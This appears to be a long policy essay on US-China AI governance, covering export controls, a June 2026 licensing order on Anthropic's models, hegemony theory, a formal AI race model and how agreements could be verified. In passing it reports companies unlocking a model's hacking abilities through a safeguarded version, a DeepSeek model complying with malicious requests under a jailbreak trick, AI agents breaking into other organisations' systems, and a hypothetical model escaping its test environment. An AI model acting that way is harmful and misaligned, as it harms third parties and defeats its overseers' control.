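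The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The results therefore show which country has the stronger models, but not which models are more useful to criminals. Criminals get the American models with safeguards on, so they may find a weaker model that helps with everything more useful than a stronger one that refuses.

Tests of the original release can also become outdated. Jin and colleagues found that the best retrained versions from other developers repeatedly matched or beat the official models of the same size. The gains were largest for small models, which are also the hardest to trace.

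### Banning Chinese models

As of mid-November 2026, the US government had not punished or restricted Chinese AI companies over their models, though it had discussed doing so. The Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List in 2025, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). A source at a Chinese laboratory, quoted in Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, suggested that Congress could make it illegal to download or use the models.

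The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on China, compares Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A congressional committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Removing it later took years and billions of dollars. The chairmen of the two committees want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

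The comparison fits the way the models are spreading, but a company can usually replace a model more easily than a carrier can replace its masts. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and could presumably move it back. Switching would take more work for a company like Anysphere, which built a product on a Chinese model.

The joint report also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. Uren calls this part "a bit handwavy", since any AI model could have hidden flaws. DoorDash, which uses several Chinese models, treats all their output as untrusted. That is sensible for a delivery company, but a government that can afford other models has little reason to risk using Chinese ones in a power grid or a weapons system.

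A ban on all use is harder to justify as a safety measure, because law-abiding companies would lose a cheap product while hackers, especially those abroad, would keep their copies. A ban's main benefit would be less dependence on China. Officials have discussed a milder step, requiring companies to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would embarrass some companies into switching, but it would stop attackers no better than a ban.

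### Building American alternatives and protecting targets

Uren would rather give companies a good American model to switch to. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reports that Congress advanced a bill in September to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The success of GPT-OSS and Nemotron suggests that customers would use American open-source models if they were good enough.

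But nobody could withdraw a dangerous American open-weight model after its release either, and Chinese laboratories could download it too. Subsidies for American open models would reduce American dependence on China but would not make misuse harder. The safest use of public money would be to fund open models that are cheap and useful but no more dangerous than those already available.

Protecting the targets works against attackers whatever model they use. Woodward and Rogoyski note in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) that the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly exploited familiar weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords. Defenders can use AI as well. In July 2025, Google's Big Sleep agent found a serious flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and its developers fixed it before attackers could use it.

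Cybersecurity is also where the American lead is most useful for safety. If open models trail closed ones by about six months at hacking, defenders with early access to the closed ones have about that long to find and fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them too. Many hospitals and small utilities cannot work that fast, because they have old systems and few specialists. Stronger cybersecurity also does not stop someone from using a model to design a pathogen.

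### The licensing letter of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive work. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

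The order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company that it now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds for it. One is a power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

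Both grounds apply only if letting someone use a model counts as an export. BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software generally was not an export. Under its rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but Fable's users see only its answers, not its weights or code.

The government could reply that a model's answers are enough for distillation, which means training another model on them. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably would not persuade a court. Engineers can similarly work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet BIS's rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, but BIS withdrew the controls a week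 later, which probably left a court little to decide.

The two sides disagree about how dangerous the model was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock the full hacking abilities of Mythos through Fable. Anthropic replied that the method exposed nothing unique to Mythos. In its tests, several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. If so, the order denied foreigners help that they could already get from a Chinese model.

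On 26 June Washington let approved organisations use Mythos again, and everyone regained access to Fable on 1 July. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to new models and to report serious safeguard failures. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The formal controls lasted 18 days, but Washington kept much of its influence. Another American developer limited its next release to a small group of partners at the government's request. In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to everyone but kept Mythos 5.1 for vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls this a de facto licensing regime.

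### How allies reacted

The order made no exception for allies at first. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might disappear overnight. Froman argues in *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* that other countries must now choose between American models they could lose at any time and weaker alternatives, many of them Chinese.

Woodward and Rogoyski compare the situation to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny access to it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

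Frontier AI is much harder to duplicate. The United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power behind it, and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year. If a country took three years to prepare a project, that cost would rise by a factor of 8 to 43. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise smaller countries to negotiate guarantees of access, share computing power with neighbours and learn to run models on their own machines, with open-weight models as a fallback.

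Neither Washington nor Beijing can switch off a model that a country has already downloaded. But Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones, and an old copy would soon fall behind newer models. A move to Chinese models has been widely predicted, but there is little evidence of it so far. Their share of OpenRouter traffic was already rising before June, so its later growth does not show that the order drove customers away.

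If licensing pushes foreign users towards Chinese models, it could make the world less safe, because those models often have weaker safeguards than the American ones they replace. This is less of a problem for a model like Mythos, whose most dangerous abilities have no Chinese equivalent yet. Licensing therefore has the best chance of reducing danger when it covers only abilities that Chinese models lack, and it should end when a comparable model is available for download.

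### What one country's law can still reach

The United States can still impose safety rules at several points.

| Where the model is | What American law can require | What it cannot prevent |
|---|---|---|
| An American laboratory | tests, delays, limits on release | similar work in other countries |
| A data centre run by an American company | checks on customers, screening of requests | use on private computers |
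| An American company that uses a Chinese model | disclosure, no use in sensitive systems | concealed use |
| A Chinese laboratory | no American chips or services | training with what it has, publishing the result |
| A private copy abroad | almost nothing | nearly any use |

Cloud providers matter because large models need so much hardware. A company that hosts Kimi K3 could screen requests much as Anthropic does for its own models, and the law could require it to. American safety rules can therefore reach Chinese models that American companies run in American data centres.

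How much it helps to regulate only the biggest providers depends on the kind of harm. Fraud, or bad medical advice from a chatbot, does more damage the more people use the model, so rules for those providers would prevent most of it. A cyberattack on a power grid may need only one capable model and one determined group, so a law that covers 99 percent of use could still fail to prevent dangers of this kind. The share of use outside the law may also grow as developers fit abilities that now need a data centre into models that run on a single machine.

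The best time to act on the gravest dangers is before a laboratory publishes a model's weights. The British and American testers published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing it. The testers could warn the public, but only Beijing could have ordered Moonshot to delay the release.

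## Whether safety rules need a dominant state

American law can't control copies of a Chinese model on computers abroad, and Chinese law can't control what Anthropic trains in California. Safety rules for both countries' laboratories must therefore come from an agreement, or from one state strong enough to impose them. Scholars of international relations have argued for half a century about whether international agreements last without a dominant state behind them, drawing mostly on evidence from trade, money and oil.

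### Why order might need a leading power

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in 1973 that the Great Depression became so severe because no country stabilised the world economy. In 1931 a banking crisis spread from Vienna to Berlin, London and New York. A leading power could have lent to banks in trouble, kept buying other countries' goods and continued long-term lending through the slump. Britain had done this before 1914. Eichengreen and DeLong, in *New preface to Charles Kindleberger, The World in Depression 1929-1939*, quote his explanation of why nobody did it in 1929: "the British couldn't and the United States wouldn't". Kindleberger (1988) recalls in *The 1930s and the 1980s* that the new Bank for International Settlements sought rescue loans for Austria but was too small.

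His argument became known as hegemonic stability theory, which holds that international rules are strongest when one state dominates. Part of the reasoning is about public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they have paid. Suppose a programme to detect dangerous AI costs 10 and is worth 30 to the world. A state that gets 60 percent of the benefit gains 18, so it will pay for the programme alone. If ten states share the benefit equally, each gains only 3, so none will pay for it alone.

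Kindleberger argued that a leader must be both able and willing to lead. The United States has the best models and most of the chips, but President Trump says it will not slow down. China is willing to host an international AI organisation, but it can't supply other countries with many advanced chips. Kindleberger feared that the world economy would similarly have one power unable to lead and another unwilling to, and that each would keep a veto without proposing anything. He preferred international institutions with real authority, though he thought this was perhaps the least likely outcome.

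A dominant state can pay for safety research by itself, but a limit on frontier AI works only if every leading developer observes it. *The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) distinguishes a "benevolent" version of the theory, in which the leader provides benefits for others, from a "coercive" one, in which it makes others contribute. Safety research needs only a benevolent leader. Imposing a limit on China would need a coercive one, and the United States has not been able to stop Chinese laboratories from following its advances within months.

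### How rules can outlast dominance

In *After Hegemony*, Keohane (1984) accepts that American dominance helped create the post-war rules on trade and money, but denies that the rules had to collapse when that dominance declined. Governments keep such arrangements because they make later agreements easier to negotiate and show what other governments are doing. A government that breaks one rule may also find others less willing to deal with it on other issues.

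His argument depends on the game being repeated. In the prisoner's dilemma scored earlier, a country that cheats on joint restraint gains one point in that round, scoring 4 instead of 3. If the other country then races in every later round, the cheat loses one point each time, scoring 2 instead of 3. If *q* is the chance after each round that there will be another, the expected number of later rounds is *q*/(1 − *q*). This is more than one when *q* is above one half, so restraint is then the better choice.

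Many people who fear an AI race think *q* could be low. If AI that improves itself gives the leader a permanent advantage, the loser will never get a chance to retaliate. Keohane notes that cooperation is easier where force is of little use, because a sudden attack can't end the game. A decisive lead in AI could end it, as a successful attack could. Keohane's reasoning about cooperation applies much better if AI remains a contest between successive models.

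AI does not meet two other conditions in Keohane's theory. He argues that rules are easier to keep than to create, but the United States did not create binding international AI rules when its lead was largest. He also notes that a government's reputation deters it from cheating only if other countries can see what it does and can still retaliate, and they can't easily see what a laboratory trains in secret.

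After a severe crisis, governments can create rules without a dominant state. Keohane's example is the International Energy Agency, whose members agreed to share oil in an emergency. A serious AI accident might also lead governments to create rules, but the agency's members were mostly allies that wanted cheap and secure oil. The United States and China would want to prevent another accident while competing over the technology that caused it.

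History since 1984 is also a weaker test of the theory than it once seemed. Keohane said in Harvard Political Review's *Discord in Global Politics* that American dominance revived after he wrote his book, partly because the Soviet Union collapsed, and that he would now change the book's title. So the international rules that survived the 1990s had a dominant state behind them again. He added that the UN Security Council was most effective in that decade, which supports Kindleberger's view.

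### What a small group can supply

Snidal argues that the decline of a dominant state can leave the world better off and divide the benefits more fairly. The detection programme shows how this could happen. Suppose a second programme also costs 10 but is worth only 15 to the world. The dominant state would gain 9 from it, less than its cost, so it pays for only the first programme.

If that state declines until it and two others each receive 30 percent of the benefits, none of them would pay for either programme alone. Together they would gain 27 from the first and 13.5 from the second, so they could all profit by sharing the cost of both, and the world would get more protection. Keohane similarly thinks that a few strong states can replace a dominant one if they watch each other and respond to what they see.

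The group that matters for frontier AI consists of only the United States and China. But a group of two has disadvantages that a group of five or six does not. Either member can block any rule. If one cheats on a joint limit, the other's obvious punishment is to abandon the limit too, which restarts the race both wanted to avoid. In a larger group, the others could punish the cheater while keeping the rule among themselves.

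*From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of how great powers handle global crises, argues that even when these states have enough power between them, they also need an institution that shapes their behaviour. Otherwise they face the usual problems of mistrust, poor information and incentives to break promises.

### How a lead affects safety in a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, uses a simple model to show how a leader's caution could depend on how close and how hostile its rival is. Teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses a safety level *s* from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

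A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth to it. If the follower lets the leader win, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to the follower. The follower is indifferent between the two when

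*s* − Δ = (1 − *e*)*s*

This simplifies to *es* = Δ, so *s* = Δ/*e*. If the leader were any more careful, the follower would gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking. If Δ is greater than *e*, then Δ/*e* is above 1, the maximum value of *s*, so the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. If enmity falls to 0.5, the safety level rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent.

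| Lead (Δ) | Safety if *e* = 0.25 | Safety if *e* = 0.5 | Safety if *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

In this model, safety falls when the lead shrinks or enmity grows. Until safety reaches its maximum, doubling the lead helps as much as halving enmity. If export controls doubled the American lead from 0.2 to 0.4 but also doubled enmity from 0.5 to 1, safety would stay at 0.4. Export controls therefore make AI safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity. The model gives both teams the same enmity, but the equation uses only the follower's, so Beijing's fear of an American victory matters more here than Washington's fear of a Chinese one.

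In the model, more information can also increase the risk of disaster. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent when neither team knows any capability, even its own, and 67 percent when each knows both capabilities. When the teams learn that they are close in capability, the follower has a reason to cut safety and the leader has to respond.

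This is consistent with Keohane's view that information helps states cooperate, because he means information about whether others are keeping an agreement, and the model has no agreements. Inspectors could reassure both countries by confirming that they were obeying a limit, but if they revealed that China was only weeks behind and the limit later failed, the race could get worse.

### What the race model leaves out

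In the model, the race ends when one team wins, so no team can punish another later. The model doesn't let a team copy its rival, although Chinese laboratories do this. It also treats safety as something that only slows a team down, but in practice some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell. Finally, it assumes that every team knows how dangerous its choices are, but a government that thinks talk of AI disaster is a hoax might choose little safety even with a large lead.

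Armstrong and colleagues suggest refining their model to include factors such as uncertain information and different levels of enmity between teams. A later model in *To Regulate or Not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds the length of the race. When teams can win quickly, those that ignore safety tend to win at society's expense, so regulation may be necessary. When the race is longer, some risk-taking can benefit society, and rules that always demand caution can do harm. The case for strict rules therefore depends partly on how soon AI could give anyone a decisive advantage.

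The most important difference between the model and the present situation may be the number of teams. Δ is the gap between the best and second-best teams, and in late 2026 both were American, so pushing China further back would not increase it. Going from two teams to five, with the same enmity and range of capabilities, raises the chance of disaster from 67 to 83 percent when every team knows the others' capabilities. A longer lead over China makes it easier for Washington to slow all American companies together, but it doesn't stop them from racing each other.

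### Do leaders spend their lead on caution?

Anthropic argues that a close race leads companies to release models before testing them properly and makes governments reluctant to regulate. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an official American test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

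These figures fit the idea that companies that are behind take less care. But Chinese companies differ from American ones in their finances, customers and regulators, so the figures do not show what would happen if American companies had a longer lead.

The United States has a mixed record of using its lead for safety. American companies didn't slow down in 2023 and early 2024, when their lead over China was longest. Amodei defends this by arguing that models were then too weak for a delay to be useful. In February 2025, with the United States still ahead, Vice President Vance warned in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but it did not become law. Abiri cites Vance's speech and the moratorium as examples of politicians using competition with China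 to argue against safety rules.

Companies became more cautious when the danger was more concrete. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview and later delayed a training run, which was easier to do because it had a lead. The government used the same lead to argue that the country should stay ahead. A lead may therefore make caution easier, but it has not reliably resulted in caution.

### Does seeking a lead make the rival more hostile?

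Beijing objects to the attempt. In Shanghai in July 2026, President Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one country's security above others', according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). China has also retaliated against American restrictions by withholding rare earths.

China wanted to be independent of American technology long before the chip controls, and the two countries would distrust each other over Taiwan even without them. The controls have not prevented talks, since Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel on AI safety. Anthropic expects talks to go best when the American advantage is large. If China is behind, it might accept terms it would refuse as an equal, but it might also postpone any agreement until it had caught up.

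Nobody can measure *e*, so the race model can't settle whether export controls have made AI safer. But it gives Washington a reason to reduce Chinese fears while trying to stay ahead. Washington could, for example, promise to share the benefits of American AI with China, though this would work only if Beijing believed the promise.

### How chips help to enforce rules on other countries

International institutions have no police or armies of their own. Keohane (1982), in *The Demand for International Regimes*, points out that rules that need enforcement depend on member states with the means to coerce others. In AI, the supply of advanced chips is one of those means, as Malaysia's export permits showed. Washington could attach safety conditions to chips in the same way, such as reporting large training runs or letting inspectors into data centres.

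The conditions a country will accept in exchange for American chips depend on its alternatives. Suppose it values American chips at 100 and the best substitute at 10. It would accept conditions with a burden of up to 90 on the same scale. If Huawei's chips became good and plentiful enough to be worth 70, that limit would fall to 30. American influence would therefore shrink well before Chinese chips were as good as American ones.

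This has barely begun, because Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's and China wants most of it. Even while the United States is the main supplier, its threat to stop supply has limits, because a country can keep using the chips it already has and a small project may not need new ones.

If China does become a major exporter, the United States could regain some of this influence by agreeing with Beijing on conditions for sales. A country that refused to admit inspectors would then have nowhere else to buy. The Nuclear Suppliers Group works in a similar way, with more suppliers. The two countries could agree on rules for their customers without trusting each other about their own laboratories, though each would be tempted to relax the rules to win sales.

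### What Europe and the middle powers can add

The European Union has little frontier AI but a large market. Its AI Act requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models in Europe to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A company that has tested a model for European regulators can use the results everywhere, so European rules may improve safety outside Europe.

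Using access to the European market to enforce rules works best for duties that a company can fulfil once at moderate expense. A rule that delayed every model by six months would give companies a reason to release elsewhere first or leave. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the rules, according to a Reuters report that Abiri cites. Market access also gives regulators little leverage over models that a company uses only internally, or that Europeans download from abroad.

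The middle powers have a stronger position in hardware. The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan have companies that neither the United States nor China can yet replace. If their governments acted together, they could attach safety conditions to these companies' sales. So far they have mostly negotiated with Washington over American controls. Acting independently would be difficult because the governments rely on American protection and the companies use American parts. But as a group, the governments could at least object if Washington dropped safety conditions to win sales.

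International rules have a poor record when the great powers don't take part. Keohane recalls that European governments kept pushing climate proposals at Kyoto that they knew the United States would not accept, and that the Clinton administration then signed an agreement Congress would never ratify. An AI treaty among middle powers could set standards for tests and incident reports, which the United States or China might adopt later, but it could not limit American or Chinese models without those countries' agreement.

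### The UN bodies and the Shanghai organisation

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-expert scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on AI governance. The panel summarises research without prescribing policy, and neither body deals with military AI. Neither needs a dominant state, because providing shared facts takes little effort and no country has to give anything up to receive them. If the panel's assessments helped the American and Chinese governments agree on how dangerous AI is, each would have less reason to dismiss the other's warnings as a tactic.

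China has started a separate organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, not including the United States, signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that eight more joined soon afterwards and that, as of August, WAICO had not yet settled its leadership and governance. Caixin Global (2026) reports that WAICO is outside the UN system and that its founders include Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Brazil.

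Beijing presented its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025 as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and said the next day that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). His attendance suggests that the UN does not see WAICO simply as a rival.

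WAICO can benefit developing countries, which have had little say in Western agreements. Xi also announced 5,000 places for them on AI courses and seminars. Organisations often use such private benefits to attract members. American farmers, for example, got cheap insurance by joining a lobbying group. But Keohane warned in 1982 that some kinds of international project fail without strong states, while the states keenest to join them have much to gain and little to give. His warning may apply to WAICO, since most of its members have no frontier laboratory to regulate.

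The founding agreement aims to keep AI beneficial, safe and fair, and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. The 2025 proposal also stressed national sovereignty and let each member develop AI according to its own circumstances. Those terms suit training and technical aid much better than they suit a common limit on powerful models.

WAICO members can work with both China and the United States. Indonesia and Brazil helped to found WAICO, but suppliers generally need an American licence to ship advanced AI chips to either country. Both countries could take Chinese training and buy American chips, and might accept safety conditions from each supplier. If WAICO and the Western countries wrote conflicting standards, members could choose the looser ones. If the two groups instead shared test methods and incident reports, countries could work with both.

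Neither the UN bodies nor WAICO can send inspectors into an American or Chinese laboratory without the host government's consent. A limit on frontier AI depends most on what Washington and Beijing will let each other check.

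## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, and what could be verified

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed to talk about the risks of AI, to warn each other about serious incidents and to keep humans involved in some military decisions. Neither had agreed to limit how powerful its AI becomes or to let the other inspect its laboratories. They had put none of these agreements in a joint document, and each government published its own account. The evidence for the newest promise, on military AI, is what American officials said afterwards.

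### From nuclear weapons to an incident channel

The first agreement came in November 2024, when President Biden and President Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own summaries of the meeting. Little cooperation followed until President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

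At the Beijing summit, the United States and China discussed AI guardrails but signed nothing on them, as Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on television that the two countries would start talks, mainly to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Five days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold government-to-government talks. He described the aim more broadly, as promoting AI and improving its governance (People's Daily Online, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

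On 20 September Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). By the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week, they had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026).

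The White House published a similar account, but said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers, while the Chinese foreign ministry kept writing "AI". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what would count as an incident. It could be a stolen model, a break-in by AI or a market crash. Neither government has said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

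### Did the November dialogue take place?

The two governments count the sessions differently. China's commerce ministry said Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first during the September trade talks, and that the next was due by the end of November (Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*). The American administration called the November session the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

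On 10 November, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that officials had exchanged views at a technical level but had nothing to announce (Prokerala's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026)). The same day, Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

Reports disagreed about the date of the dialogue. MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, expected it in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The Taiwanese newspaper *United Daily News* reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November. No public account of a November session had appeared by early December, so whether one took place is unconfirmed. Abiri, the law professor who criticised "Regulation Sacrifice", proposed in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November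 that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a system.

### What Bessent and Trump reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, AsiaOne, 2026).

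VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. China's state news agency reported that Xi had called on both countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). That is compatible with Bessent's account but is not a promise about weapons. Trump, Xi and President Putin issued a joint statement after they met. The subjects that The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) lists include nuclear risks and UN reform, but not AI.

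Bessent also described the promise in different ways, first applying it to "any military decisions", then to "major military actions", and later saying that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. If a general ordered an attack and drones then chose their own targets, that would break the first version but satisfy the last. The governments still have to decide which actions count as major and how much a human must do, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

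Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details of their content or timing (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). In Shenzhen he had said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". He may want rules that bind only the two countries, while Beijing wants the UN to have a central role. Kyle Chan of Brookings told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

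| Date | What the countries agreed | Who put it on record |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | both governments, in separate summaries |
| May 2026 | talks on AI between the governments | officials on both sides, in spoken remarks |
| September 2026 | an incident channel and a dialogue | both governments, in separate statements |
| November 2026 | humans take part in major military decisions | Bessent, in a television interview |
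| November 2026 | "joint guardrails", still to be worked out | Trump, at a press briefing |

### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Many more governments have been discussing weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. They meet in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts landmines and blinding lasers. A group of experts had until the end of 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The treaty's review conference was scheduled for 16 to 20 November, the same week as the Shenzhen summit. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so the United States, China or Russia alone can block a new treaty.

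China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. A weapon would have to be lethal and indiscriminate, work without any human intervention, keep learning by itself and be impossible to stop once started, so one with a working off switch would not be covered.

The United States has preferred voluntary principles to a treaty. Pentagon policy from 2023 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that lets a weapon choose targets after a person has activated it. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a UN General Assembly committee, and five countries, including the United States and Russia, voted against it.

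The broadest version of the promise Bessent reported would go further than either country's position in Geneva, which is a reason to read it narrowly until it is put in writing.

### Checking incident reports

An incident channel needs less verification than the other promises, because a country can benefit from a warning without knowing whether others were withheld. The channel could reduce the danger in a scenario described by Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted by The Straits Times, in which American AI agents get into Chinese infrastructure by accident and Washington has to convince Beijing that this is not an attack.

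A useful alert would therefore contain facts that the other country can check, such as which internet addresses the agents are using and when the company will shut the agents down. If the traffic stopped on time, Beijing would have some reason to believe the warning. It still could not be sure the break-in was an accident, since a government could stage an attack and then apologise for it.

Outsiders can discover some incidents themselves. In 1986, a Swedish nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government admitted the accident. When OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems last summer, an Australian government data portal was among the targets. But a model that escapes its test environment and stays inside the company's network leaves no trace abroad.

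Hiding several incidents would be riskier than hiding one. If outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering each hidden incident, independent of the others, a country that hides five has a 67 percent chance of being caught at least once.

The channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Military contacts have improved since, and officials from both countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 to discuss crisis communications. But a memorandum on preventing accidents, which Beijing announced after the September summit, was still unfinished in November. The Korea Times attributes the delay partly to disagreement within the American administration.

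### Checking that humans stay in control

Inspectors could count missiles, but they cannot see from outside whether a human controls a weapon, because that depends on software and orders. The same drone can wait for an operator's approval before each strike or fire by itself. A programmer may be able to switch it between the two in minutes, so a demonstration would show inspectors only how the drone behaved that day.

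A human can also take part in a decision without having much control over it. If an AI system proposes 600 targets an hour to one officer, who must approve or reject each of them, the officer has six seconds for each decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants AI to speed up its decisions, and that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations.

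The nuclear promise of 2024 is as hard to check as the one on conventional weapons, but it is easier to keep. A leader has good reason to keep control of the decision to launch nuclear weapons, whatever the other country does. Automation offers a greater advantage in conventional weapons. An enemy can cut a drone off from its operator by jamming radio signals, so a drone that can continue alone may succeed where a supervised one fails.

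The two countries could still make misunderstandings less likely by exchanging definitions and telling each other which kinds of action need a person's approval. They could also keep records of those approvals to examine after an accident, although a government that had broken the promise could withhold or alter its records.

### Checking a limit on training

To enforce a limit on training, inspectors would need to know how many advanced chips each country has, where they are, what they are calculating and how many more the factories are making. Intelligence agencies can help count and locate the chips, but learning what a chip is calculating requires access or special technology.

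**Chip registers.** A register would list the serial number, owner and location of each advanced AI chip. Manufacturers already keep sales records, and inspectors could compare a random sample of chips with the list. If 1 percent of the chips in a large data centre had disappeared, a sample of 300 would reveal at least one missing chip about 95 percent of the time.

Sampling a list cannot reveal chips that were never on it. Estimates of smuggling into China differ so widely that Beijing could leave several hundred thousand H100-equivalents out of its first declaration without contradicting those estimates. A register would be more reliable for new chips, because the manufacturer could record them before they leave the factory.

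**Data-centre inspection.** Large data centres are easy to find. With servers and cooling, 100,000 H100 chips need about 140 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellite images can show a site of that size, and electricity records can confirm that it is running. A hidden cluster of 10,000 chips would need about 14 megawatts and could pass for a factory.

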